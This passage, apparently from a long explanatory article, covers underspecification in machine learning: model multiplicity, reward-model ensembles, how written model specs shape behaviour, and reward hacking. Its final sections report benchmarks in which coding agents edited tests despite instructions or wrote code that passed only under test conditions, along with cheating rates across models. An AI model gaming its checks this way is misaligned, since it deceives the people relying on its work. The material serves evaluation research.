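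Models that are similarly accurate can also make the same predictions in most cases. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built 78 scoring systems that predict whether a prisoner in Catalonia will return to prison within five years of release. The systems were similarly accurate but gave quite different weights to factors such as education and criminal history. Two systems picked at random still made the same prediction for about 91 per cent of the people in the test. All 78 made the same prediction for nearly 70 per cent of them, so the ambiguity was just over 30 per cent. Most of the disagreement concerned people whose scores were close to the threshold.

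Accuracy alone could not have guaranteed this much agreement. Singh and Castillo prove a limit on how often models with a given average error can disagree. Disagreement is greatest when the models' errors are spread as evenly as possible over the cases. The systems from which the search began were wrong about roughly 35 per cent of people. With 78 models at that error rate, the average pair could disagree on up to about 46 per cent of people. The actual figure was 9 per cent because the models mostly made the same mistakes.

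Singh and Castillo suggest that the systems may have agreed partly because they had to meet requirements beyond accuracy. Every system had to raise a person's score when a risk factor got worse, and to have similar error rates for different groups of prisoners. Each requirement rules out some models that accuracy alone would allow, which may have left less room for disagreement.

### Reward models under pressure

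Disagreement becomes more serious when another system searches for inputs that exploit it. Language model developers often train a *reward model* on pairs of answers that people have compared, and use it to score new answers. They then train the language model, called the policy, to produce answers that score highly.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much a reward model depends on its seeds. They pretrained a model five times and fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. Under the standard formula for comparisons, adding a constant to the scores of all answers to the same prompt changes nothing, so they removed this freedom with a small penalty that keeps scores near zero.

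The reward models were almost equally good at predicting people's choices in held-out comparisons. Those with 3 billion parameters, the largest size, averaged 69.2 per cent accuracy on conversations with an assistant (standard deviation 0.6 percentage points) and 71.4 per cent on summaries of online posts (standard deviation 0.8 points).

The researchers then used the reward models for *best-of-n* selection, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. With 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different ones more than half the time, at every size and on both tasks. Each also scored the other's choices much lower than the other did, and the gap did not disappear in larger models.

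As the language model was trained with reinforcement learning on the summary task, the reward models disagreed more and more about how to rank new summaries. The disagreement grew most when the language model was free to move far from its original behaviour, and when the reward models came from different pretraining runs. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the comparisons largely determine accuracy on familiar answers, but not how to score the answers that optimisation produces.

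One remedy is to average the scores of several reward models, so that a mistake by one counts for less. A larger reward model compared the selected summaries with ordinary ones. It preferred the selected summary 85.3 per cent of the time when a single reward model had chosen it, 87.3 per cent when the choice came from a group of five that differed only in fine-tuning, and 90 per cent when it came from a group of five from different pretraining runs. The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the others, so it may share some of their errors. A separate language model that had not seen the comparisons also preferred the groups' choices, but its judgements showed more cases in which further training made the answers worse.

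Building a group of models from different pretraining runs is expensive. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on another reward model design, describes cheaper alternatives, such as sharing one network among several scoring layers or averaging the weights of several models into one. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the low-cost methods they reviewed vary only the fine-tuning, which was less effective in their tests than varying the pretraining.

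### When every model has the same flaw

Even the groups of reward models from different pretraining runs did not stop the language model from exploiting errors that all their members shared. In the human preference comparisons for the assistant, about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained a list. After training against a group of five reward models, about half of the assistant's answers contained one. Summaries became twice as long, although preferred summaries had been only slightly longer than rejected ones. In a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

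All the members of a group gave these changes high scores, so comparing the scores did not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that models trained on the same data tend to disagree about borderline cases near that data but can make the same wrong guess about unfamiliar ones. Optimisation moves the language model towards those unfamiliar answers. Agreement therefore does not establish that a behaviour is safe. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) also notes that models can agree and all be wrong.

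A flaw that appears in every run has two possible explanations. A model without the flaw may get a lower score, as in the case of the photographs with ink marks. Or a model without it may score just as well, but training rarely finds one. Suppose a pipeline produces such a flaw in 99 runs out of 100. The chance that fifty runs with different seeds would all have it is about 61 per cent, and the developers could then easily conclude that any model without the flaw would score lower.

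One way to separate the two explanations is to remove the suspected shortcut and train again. D'Amour and colleagues did this with a system that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. They had trained 15 versions with similar scores, using five seeds for each of three types of network. Doctors order more blood tests for patients they are worried about, often at unusual hours, so the time of a test can help predict the diagnosis even though it doesn't measure kidney function. When they shifted the times in the test records and removed unrelated blood tests, the versions' scores fell by different amounts.

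They then trained a version without information about the time of day, and it scored just as well on the ordinary held-out data. The original specification had therefore allowed a model that did not use this information. This check works only for shortcuts that somebody already suspects, whereas deliberately training models to disagree can sometimes reveal unsuspected ones.

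## How much do written rules determine what a language model does?

Companies that train language models also describe in ordinary prose how they want the models to behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Both are partial specifications, but they are harder to measure than the two rules of the records desk, because readers can interpret the prose differently and trained models follow it imperfectly.

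### What the rulebooks contain

OpenAI published the first Model Spec in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the spec combines a few hard rules that users and developers cannot override with a larger set of defaults that they can. Every instruction has a level of authority, and when two conflict, a model should follow the one with more authority. A user can therefore override the default against abuse by asking for a mocking "roast", but cannot override the safety rules to get help with a bomb. The spec also includes worked examples for some hard cases, such as a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should supply the plan without first asking the user to justify the business ethically.

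Several of the revisions listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* filled gaps that new uses had exposed. In September 2025, OpenAI instructed agents to stay within an agreed scope and limit irreversible side effects. It added guidance on users who show signs of delusions or mania in October, and principles for users under 18 in December. In August 2026, it clarified how models should handle false premises.

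Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models on 21 January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as a detailed account of the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. It keeps some absolute bans, such as one on help with biological weapons, but *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports a general shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles. Principles usually apply to more situations than rules do, but they fully determine what the model should do in fewer of them.

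OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow the Model Spec. Training can lag behind revisions to the spec and can't cover every situation, and a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that lead to wrong ones elsewhere. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests that OpenAI released in March 2026 to measure how closely its models comply. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, argues that all developers who publish such documents should report how closely their models follow them. But two models could each follow every rule and still behave differently, so measuring compliance doesn't show how much of a model's behaviour the rules determine.

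### How a rule reaches the model

The best-known way to train a model on written principles is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe the procedure:

1. Start with a model that follows instructions even when they are harmful, and collect its replies to harmful requests.
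2. Have a copy of the model criticise each reply in the light of one principle, picked at random, and have the original model revise the reply. Repeat this several times, with a new principle each time.
3. Train a new model on the revised replies, along with ordinary helpful ones.
4. Have the new model write pairs of replies, and have a model choose the one in each pair that better follows a randomly picked principle.
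5. Use these choices as the reward for reinforcement learning.

The text affects the model only through a series of judgements, each applying one principle to one case. The same text would produce a different model if the judgements were different. Because each judgement uses a single principle, the procedure has no step for deciding which of two conflicting principles should take priority.

Other methods depend on interpretation too. Rule-based rewards break a specification into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply contains profanity, and combine the answers into a score. Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason through the written safety rules before it replies.

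### Making models choose between values

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for requests on which such documents give unclear or contradictory guidance. Their method had five steps:

1. Draw two values at random from a list of 3,307 that earlier researchers had found in real conversations with Claude. They drew 150,000 pairs.
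2. Have a language model write a request that forces a trade-off between the two values, and then two more versions in which the user already favours one of them. After removing failed attempts, they had more than 410,000 requests.
3. Collect replies from twelve models: five from OpenAI, five from Anthropic and one each from Google and xAI.
4. For each value, have Claude 4 Opus describe seven ways of replying, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and match every reply to one of them.
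5. Calculate the standard deviation of the models' scores for each value, and take the larger of the two as the disagreement.

In one request, a user asks for a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely save half its computing costs, with no caveats. The models' responses are scored on two values, task adherence and business optimisation. If three of five models scored 6 on task adherence and two scored 2, the standard deviation would be 2.0. If the first three scored 1 on business optimisation and the other two scored 3, it would be 1.0. The disagreement is the larger of the two, 2.0. Zhang and colleagues count a disagreement of 1.5 or more as high, which guarantees that at least two models are three or more points apart on one of the values.

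More than 70,000 of some 300,000 varied requests produced wide divergence across most of the twelve models. The researchers designed the requests to create conflict, so this result can't be used to estimate how often models diverge in ordinary use. The models also come from companies with different rules, so their differences are weak evidence about any one document.

The five OpenAI models are a better test, since OpenAI trains them all towards the same specification. Zhang and colleagues gave three judge models the Model Spec, a request and a reply, and each judge labelled the reply compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. A reply passed if at least two judges found it compliant, so "failing" includes replies whose status was unclear. The table shows the results for 1,000 requests of each type.

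| Requests | All five models pass | Some pass | None pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 22.8% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 57.1% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 77.0% | 5.1% |

The disagreements in the bottom row have several causes. In 17.9 per cent of those cases, the models behaved very differently but all complied with the specification, so the text left the behaviour open. In one such case, a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence. Every model refused to explain how to make a gun, but some suggested safe alternatives and others offered nothing. In the 77 per cent where only some models passed, the judges could use the text to distinguish acceptable replies from unacceptable ones. Much of this disagreement came from models failing to follow the specification, which better wording might not fix.

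Zhang and colleagues sorted requests by how much five OpenAI models disagreed in their replies. All five failed on 9.7 per cent of the requests with high disagreement and 0.7 per cent of those with low disagreement. They argue that if five quite different replies all fail, the specification may exclude every reasonable one. For example, when a user requests information that has both legitimate and dangerous uses, refusing can violate the principle of assuming good intentions, while helping can violate the safety rules. In the report's terms, the compliant set for that request would be empty.

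This explanation fits their examples, but the percentages alone don't establish it. A difficult request could cause both more disagreement and more mistakes, even under a perfectly consistent specification. And in about 90 per cent of the high-disagreement cases, at least one of the five models produced a reply that passed.

Low disagreement between models didn't prove that they complied with the specification either. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The judges found that this violated principles about presenting any point of view, although the refusals appear to follow from the specification's commitment to factual accuracy.

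### When the judges disagree

The judges often disagreed about the same reply. Across 5,000 replies, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 per cent as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 flagged 35.5 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 per cent. Pairs of judges agreed between 67.5 and 76.8 per cent of the time.

Some of this agreement would occur by luck. *Fleiss' kappa* corrects for that by comparing the observed agreement, P, with the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ:

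κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Kappa measures how much of the possible improvement on chance agreement the judges achieved. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judges flagged about 40 per cent of replies on average, and two judges who flagged 40 per cent at random would agree with probability 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. The average observed agreement was 0.72, so kappa is (0.72 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.42.

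Zhang and colleagues found that most of the conflicting verdicts came from different interpretations of the text. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The reply listed ordinary science topics and left those two out. o3 judged the reply compliant because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out well-established theories violated the requirement to be factual. To settle the disagreement, the specification would need to state whether a deliberate omission counts as an inaccuracy.

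The results therefore depend heavily on how the judges' verdicts are combined. If one judge's objection is enough to fail a reply, the share of high-disagreement cases in which all five models fail rises from 9.7 to 49.4 per cent. The figures also apply to the rules and models of the time. The judges used the April 2025 Model Spec, which OpenAI has revised at least four times since, and OpenAI scheduled all five models to leave ChatGPT by the end of August 2026. The September 2025 revision changed the guidance on refusals to encourage more helpful replies, which bears directly on the self-defence case.

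Some disagreements had nothing to do with the wording of any rule. Claude 4 Opus refused to write a study plan for synthetic biology, but Claude 4 Sonnet was willing to. Zhang and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to a separate safety filter that Anthropic added to Opus. On another request, larger models refused to write code using "unsafe" types, a standard feature of the programming language Rust, while smaller ones correctly treated the request as harmless.

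The format of a test can also create apparent differences in values. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models to rank values in the abstract and then to choose between actions in dilemmas. When the models had to pick a side in the dilemmas but could answer "depends" or "equal preference" about the abstract values, the ranking implied by their choices often matched the abstract one well. For one large model, the correlation between the two was about 0.7, compared with about 0.2 when both parts forced a choice. When both parts allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models because few firm choices remained. A forced choice can make a weak preference look like a settled priority. Zhang and colleagues avoided the worst of this problem by letting models reply freely, but their requests still pushed the models towards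 one value or the other.

### Borrowing from the interpretation of statutes

Courts have methods for dealing with ambiguous rules, and He and colleagues apply some of them to language models. They begin with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. They told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under these laws during a lockdown for a deadly virus, and that a couple wanted to go down to the lobby. GPT-4 replied that it would lock them in the lift to keep them safe. When the researchers added that some time had passed, it let them out because continued confinement might do more harm. Both decisions have some basis in the first law.

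To measure this kind of ambiguity, He and colleagues turned 56 principles from an earlier version of Claude's constitution into rules. Five open-weight language models then judged whether replies from real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half the cases. For a rule that a reply should show a desire only for humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85 per cent of cases. This measure has the same weakness as the ambiguity of a Rashomon set, since one dissenter is enough for a case to count as ambiguous.

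Their other measure, the Shannon entropy of the verdicts, reflects how evenly the judges split. It is 0 if all five agree, 0.72 bits if one dissents and 0.97 bits if they split three to two.

Lawyers reduce disagreement by settling in advance how to read a statute. Under *textualism* they keep to the words, and under *purposivism* they consider what the law is for. More specific conventions, called canons of construction, cover matters such as whether a court may fill in a case the drafters omitted. He et al. wrote twelve instructions based on these approaches and gave each one to all five judges. For the five most contested rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when the judges had no instruction. Different instructions helped with different rules, and for some rules only a few helped. The compliant set for a prose specification thus depends on the method of interpretation as well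 as the text, and a rulebook that doesn't specify the method leaves that choice to whoever applies it.

The alternative is to rewrite the rule. He and colleagues had one language model propose new wordings and another judge real replies under each of the twelve instructions, and they kept wordings that reduced the disagreement. On 5,000 new conversations, the average entropy for a rule to "minimize overall threats to humanity" fell from 0.413 bits to 0.033 bits after it was rewritten to tell the model to prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm.

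But rewriting a rule to increase agreement can also change its meaning. One original rule required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, and its replacement required them not to "promote or condone" these things. Entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027 bits. A soup recipe clearly satisfies the new rule, but a strict reader could say it breaks the old one because it does nothing to oppose torture. The new rule is easier to apply partly because it requires less. Most of the seven people who compared the selected rewrites with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that a rule can be applied more consistently without matching what its author intended.

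### The discretion left to annotators

Even when each principle is clear, principles can favour different replies. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, studied how often this happens in two public datasets in which people had compared pairs of replies. They asked GPT-4o which reply, if either, each of 21 principles favoured. They classed a pair as *consensus* if at least one principle favoured one reply and none favoured the other, *conflict* if two principles favoured different replies, and *indifference* if no principle favoured either.

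Principles conflicted in 15 to 20 per cent of pairs. In those cases, and in cases of indifference, the principles alone can't determine the better reply, so the annotator decides. Rewriting the list doesn't easily remove this discretion, because adding principles reduces indifference but tends to create more conflicts, while narrowing them reduces conflicts but leaves more pairs uncovered.

When there was a consensus among the principles, people still went against it 28.9 per cent of the time in Anthropic's dataset, and 14 to 20 per cent in the other, depending on whether they were judging safety, helpfulness or overall quality. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), a paper that applies theories of textual interpretation to AI, describes such choices as misreading or ignoring the text. That seems too harsh, because Buyl and colleagues took their principles from a separate project,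 and Anthropic had largely let its annotators follow their own intuitions. The figure measures how far those intuitions differ from this list, as GPT-4o interprets it. GPT-4o contradicted the consensus less than 1 per cent of the time, which is unsurprising because it also supplied the verdicts that defined the consensus.

The annotators' priorities carried over to the reward models more than to the language models trained with them. Buyl and colleagues inferred how each annotator, human or model, ranked the principles when they conflicted, then measured the share of pairs of principles that two annotators ranked in opposite orders. On Anthropic's dataset, two reward models trained on the human choices differed from the people on 14 and 21 per cent of these pairs. The language models trained with those reward models differed on 71 and 44 per cent, slightly more than before the training. The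 researchers measured the language models' priorities by asking them which of two replies was better, so the replies the models write themselves might show closer agreement. Still, neither the list of principles nor the human choices determined how these language models ranked the principles.

### What would the models have done without the rules?

When several models follow a rule, they might have behaved the same way without it. A *no-specification control* tests this by giving the same models the same task without the specification.

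Suppose five language models run the records desk, first without its two rules and then with them. The table gives invented results for four of the eight situations.

| Situation | Answer under the rules | Models answering yes without the rules | Models answering yes with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Staff, ordinary document, approved | yes | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 3. Staff, confidential document, approved | yes | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
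| 5. Outsider, ordinary document, approved | yes | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 7. Outsider, confidential document, not approved | open | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

With the rules, the models agree completely in all four situations, but the rules caused this agreement only in situation 5. In situation 1, the models would have released the document without the rules. In situation 3, they all ignore the rule. In situation 7, the rules don't determine the answer, and the models agree because they are all habitually cautious.

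Subtracting the control helps, but the result still doesn't measure determinacy. Across these situations, an average of 85 per cent of pairs of models agree without the rules, so the rules raise agreement by only 15 points, even though they settle three of the four decisions. The difference measures how much the rules changed agreement, so it leaves out questions that the rules settle but on which the models already agreed.

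Grynets and colleagues used this control with their rules for moving databases from Oracle to PostgreSQL. They kept the language models and the 75 pieces of code fixed and varied only the specification. The table shows the share of converted code that PostgreSQL loaded without error, and how often the models made the same decisions about the conversion.

| | Without the specification | With the full specification |
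|---|---|---|
| Code that loads, two models | 72.0% | 97.3% |
| Code that loads, three models | 60.0% | 88.0% |
| Agreement, two models | 83.2% | 79.7% |
| Agreement, three models | 83.1% | 83.8% |

The specification made the code much more likely to load but hardly changed agreement between the two models. They already agreed on most decisions because they shared programming conventions. For example, they used the same error codes every time, with or without a rule. A rule that offered several options lowered agreement on that decision from 89 to 52 per cent. A version of the specification without the documents on program logic reduced overall agreement to 72.6 per cent.

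The specification also did not make the results more accurate. On a separate set of programs, Grynets and colleagues compared the data from the converted code with the data from a live Oracle database. The converted code gave the right data in 19 of 42 checks both with and without the specification. With it, the failures included fewer wrong values and more missing tables or other objects.

The researchers recorded one change to the specification as a success because two models differed less often after it. When they later checked whether the models followed the rule in question, they found that the two had become more alike by breaking it more often. Compliance had fallen from 57 to 50 per cent for one model and from 20 to 3 per cent for the other.

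Programmers met a similar problem long before language models. One way to make software more reliable is to have several teams write the same program independently and compare the outputs, assuming that the teams will rarely make the same mistake. Grynets and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which found that independently written programs can have correlated failures. If two programs each fail on one input in a hundred and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in ten thousand. Correlated failures coincide more often, so comparing the outputs misses more mistakes than expected.

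The OpenAI models in the study by Zhang and colleagues show the same pattern. All five passed in 17.9 per cent of the cases where they disagreed strongly. If they had failed independently and equally often, each would have failed in about 29 per cent of these cases, and all five would have failed together in about 0.2 per cent. In fact, all five failed together in 5.1 per cent. A contradiction in the specification could cause these shared failures, but so could shared training data or requests that are hard for every model.

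### The same rule in a different place

Two documents that contain the same rules have the same compliant set, wherever the rules appear, but they can affect a language model differently. Grynets and colleagues placed one rule about text fields, word for word, in different parts of a document and measured how often two models followed it. The models did what the rule required 19 per cent of the time without it, 23 per cent with it in a paragraph at the end, 42 per cent with it in the main table of decisions, and 34 per cent with it in both places. One model accounted for almost all of the difference, since the other complied at most 6 per cent of the time wherever the rule appeared.

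Adding instructions on how to use the specification, including the ambiguity-stop convention, had no measurable effect. The models flagged open questions no more precisely than before, and compliance with the text-field rule went from 42 to 39 per cent.

Following a rule can also make the result worse. One entry in the specification included an example of how to declare a list of text values. The models wrote no invalid declarations of this kind without the specification, but when given it, they copied the example's approach and wrote ten. Measuring compliance alone would have made this look like an improvement.

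Small differences in these results mean little, because a language model can write different code each time. Grynets and colleagues repeated the comparison three times on 25 of the pieces of code. The change in agreement from adding the specification typically varied by 14.4 percentage points between identical runs, and for one decision it went from a gain of 23.3 points to a loss of 9.3. They estimate a variation of about 8 points for all 75 pieces. The rise from 83.1 to 83.8 per cent is therefore indistinguishable from no change, and the experiment could have missed a real gain or loss of several points. The 25-point rise in code that loads is too large for this variation to explain.

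The experiment covered one specification, for an invented company, and one kind of database migration, where engineers have strong conventions. A specification might change agreement much more on questions without an accepted answer, such as how a chatbot should discuss a divisive political issue. The comparison of OpenAI's models can't show whether it does, because OpenAI trained all of them towards the Model Spec. A proper control would be another version of the same model trained without the Model Spec.

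## What does a search for compliant but unwanted behaviour show?

Running several models under the same rules reveals only the behaviour those models happen to produce. If they share a habit that avoids the worst compliant behaviour, it may never appear. A more direct method is to look for it on purpose. If C(S) is the compliant set of a specification S, and L(π) is the loss from a policy π judged by the target, the search is an optimisation problem:

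maximise L(π) over all π in C(S)

At the records desk, a search can simply try all eight compliant policies and find the four that give outsiders confidential documents without approval.

Most compliant sets are too large to search exhaustively, so a search usually stops before it reaches the maximum. It can still establish lower bounds. One compliant policy with a loss of 60 proves that the worst-case loss is at least 60, and two compliant policies that differ on a fifth of all inputs prove that the set's diameter is at least 20 per cent. Further searching can only raise these bounds. The same reasoning applies to the tests with mutants, where one surviving mutant proves that a specification allows an error.

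A failed search doesn't give an upper bound unless it was exhaustive. A solver can sometimes search exhaustively without examining policies one at a time, by proving that no policy both complies and has a loss above 50. Without such a proof, finding nothing could mean that the gap is small or that the search was weak.

### What can random trials rule out?

Suppose a tester runs a system on n random inputs and sees no failures. The bound for random examples in program synthesis applies here too, with the system as the only candidate. With 95 per cent confidence, its failure rate p satisfies

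p ≤ ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate is at most about 1 per cent. The same calculation applies to training runs. If 50 networks trained with different seeds all lack a flaw, the pipeline produces that flaw in at most about 6 per cent of runs.

The bound covers only inputs that resemble the sample. Random requests may seldom or never include situation 7, but an outsider who wants a confidential document can send that request every time. Someone who chooses the inputs needs only one that fails, and even a million random trials without a failure can't rule out that one exists.

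Similarly, an optimiser can find policies that random sampling misses. If one compliant policy in a million is harmful, random draws will almost never include it. But a search directed towards harm, or towards something correlated with it, may find that policy quickly.

### Training models to disagree

Retraining a network with new seeds randomly samples the models its training pipeline can produce. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) search more deliberately. They train several models at once on the same data and penalise them for relying on the same features.

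They define the degree of underspecification by how many ways there are to fit the data and still make different predictions. Let H be the model class and H′ its largest subset in which every model has a low error on the training and validation data, and any two models give different answers on almost all inputs from outside the usual distribution. The degree is then

vol(H′) / vol(H)

where vol is the volume of a set of models. This definition can't work literally for the yes-or-no tasks the paper considers. If two models give opposite answers to an input, a third must agree with one of them, so H′ could never contain more than two models. In practice, Teney and colleagues use a weaker requirement and see how many models can meet it.

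The requirement concerns each model's *input gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the input affects the output most. For each pair of models, the penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients. It is 1 if the gradients are parallel and 0 if they are perpendicular, meaning the models respond to different changes.

Models can satisfy this requirement trivially. An image has so many pixels that each model can be sensitive to a different few while they all give the same answers on every real image. A further penalty therefore keeps the gradients close to the directions in which real images vary, which the researchers estimate from unlabelled examples.

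Teney and colleagues tested the method on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In the training data, any one of the four pictures is enough to predict the label. In each of the four test sets, only one of the pictures still predicts it. The table gives the accuracy of the best model on each test set, which is achievable in practice only if someone can identify that model.

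| Training method | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.8% | 50.0% | about 50% | 50.0% |
| Eight models with both penalties | 96.5% | 85.1% | 61.1% | 62.1% |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 99.7% | 90.9% | 81.4% | 67.4% |
| Trained on data like the test set | 99.9% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 68.6% |

Standard training produced models that used only the digit and guessed on the other three test sets. Training several models from different starting points, without the penalties, gave the same result. The deliberate search found at least four different ways to fit the data, so repeated runs alone would have wrongly suggested that the data determined the behaviour. Without the penalty on unrealistic gradients, even 1,024 models had a lower average accuracy (71.9 per cent) than the eight models trained with both penalties (76.2 per cent before fine-tuning).

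The method also worked on a medical task, detecting tumours in tissue images from hospitals not in the training data. The researchers kept most of a trained network fixed and retrained only its final stage. Standard training was 68.4 per cent accurate at the new hospitals, with almost no variation between seeds. Of the models trained to differ, some scored higher and others lower, and the best of twelve averaged 81.6 per cent. Their accuracy on images from the training hospitals didn't predict which would do well at the new ones.

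Choosing the best model therefore requires information from the new hospitals, although fewer than 1,000 labelled images were enough to rank the models almost perfectly. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) uses unlabelled examples from the new setting to train models that differ, then uses a few labels from that setting to choose between them. These labels serve the same purpose as a user's answers to distinguishing inputs in program synthesis.

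### When can a proxy reward be hacked?

Reinforcement learning also searches through policies. It selects for high reward rather than harm, but it can find harmful policies if the reward favours them. In one well-known case, a boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting bonuses instead of following the course.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when this can happen. They compare the true reward with a *proxy*, the reward that the system actually optimises. Let J be a policy's expected return. The proxy is *hackable* over a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

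J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then looks like an improvement but makes things worse. If there is no such pair, the proxy is unhackable.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, earning a true reward of 1 for each. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which earns more true reward. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. This proxy increases only when the robot cleans more of those two rooms, so the true reward doesn't fall even if the robot stops cleaning the kitchen.

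This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the attic and the kitchen, and cleans the bedroom 99 per cent of the time. Its proxy return is 1.99 and its true return is 2.99. If it instead always cleans the attic and the bedroom but never the kitchen, its proxy return rises to 2 and its true return falls to 2.

Skalse and colleagues prove that both cases hold generally. For any true reward and any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is an unhackable proxy that is not constant and doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or treat all policies as equal (assuming the true reward does not treat them all as equal itself). Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy doesn't remove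 this restriction, as the robot's switch from 1.99 to 2 illustrates.

Almost every practical proxy is therefore hackable, so hackability is a poor guide to danger. The definition doesn't account for how large the loss is or how likely training is to find the harmful policy. It also counts pairs that nobody would worry about. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but training the robot to wash dishes is very unlikely to involve giving up such a policy.

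*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hackability relative to a base policy, such as typical human behaviour. A proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under that policy, but maximising it earns less true reward than the policy does. Suppose a human cleaner does each room half the time, which earns 1.5 on average. A robot that maximises the proxy for the attic and bedroom earns at least 2, so that proxy is not hackable. The proxy for the attic alone is hackable, because a robot that maximises it might earn only 1.

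The result also depends on the strength of the optimiser, because a proxy that works well with a weak optimiser may fail with a stronger one. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the true reward at first rose along with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed as optimisation continued.

### How often do agents exploit tests?

Coding agents search for programs that pass tests, and some of those programs don't do what the user asked. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measure how often this happens by making the tests contradict the task description. They either change one expected answer, for example from 2 to 3, or keep the original test and add a contradictory copy. They tell agents to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so an agent can pass only by violating its instructions.

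OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of tasks adapted from SWE-bench with one changed answer and 54 per cent of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9 per cent of shorter LiveCodeBench problems with one changed answer. Some agents edited the tests despite being told not to, and others wrote code that produced the expected results only under test conditions.

The rate depended heavily on the instructions. For LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92 per cent with loose instructions to 1 per cent with instructions to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. The same change lowered the rate for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, from over 85 per cent to 33 per cent. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, letting agents hand the problem to a human reduced GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 per cent but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the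 tests reduced the rate to nearly zero, although agents then solved fewer of the original tasks.

None of these changes altered which programs would pass the tests, so the gap between the tests and the description stayed the same. But how often agents exploited that gap varied from almost always to almost never.

### Does the rate measure the gap or the model?

The rate also varies between models given the same tasks. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among the 20 models it covers, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. The highest rates were 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic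 Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

Small differences in this ranking mean little because the rates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1 per cent, for example, has a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. But the highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest on the same scenarios. A company that tested its task design only with GPT-6.2 Astra might miss flaws that another model would exploit if the company switched to it.

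A high rate of exploits doesn't show that the gap in the specification is large. An agent that uses the same harmless loophole in every run has a rate of 100 per cent, while an agent that finds a disastrous loophole once in a thousand runs has a rate of 0.1 per cent. The most useful result for the specification's author is a list of the different exploits that any model has found, with the loss from each.

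A tester can learn about the specification by keeping the models fixed and changing the tasks. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks that require software tools and offer natural shortcuts, such as skipping a check. Simple changes to make the environment harder to exploit lowered the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7 per cent, without reducing task success. This is good evidence that the changes worked against these models, although some of the remaining loopholes may just be harder to find.

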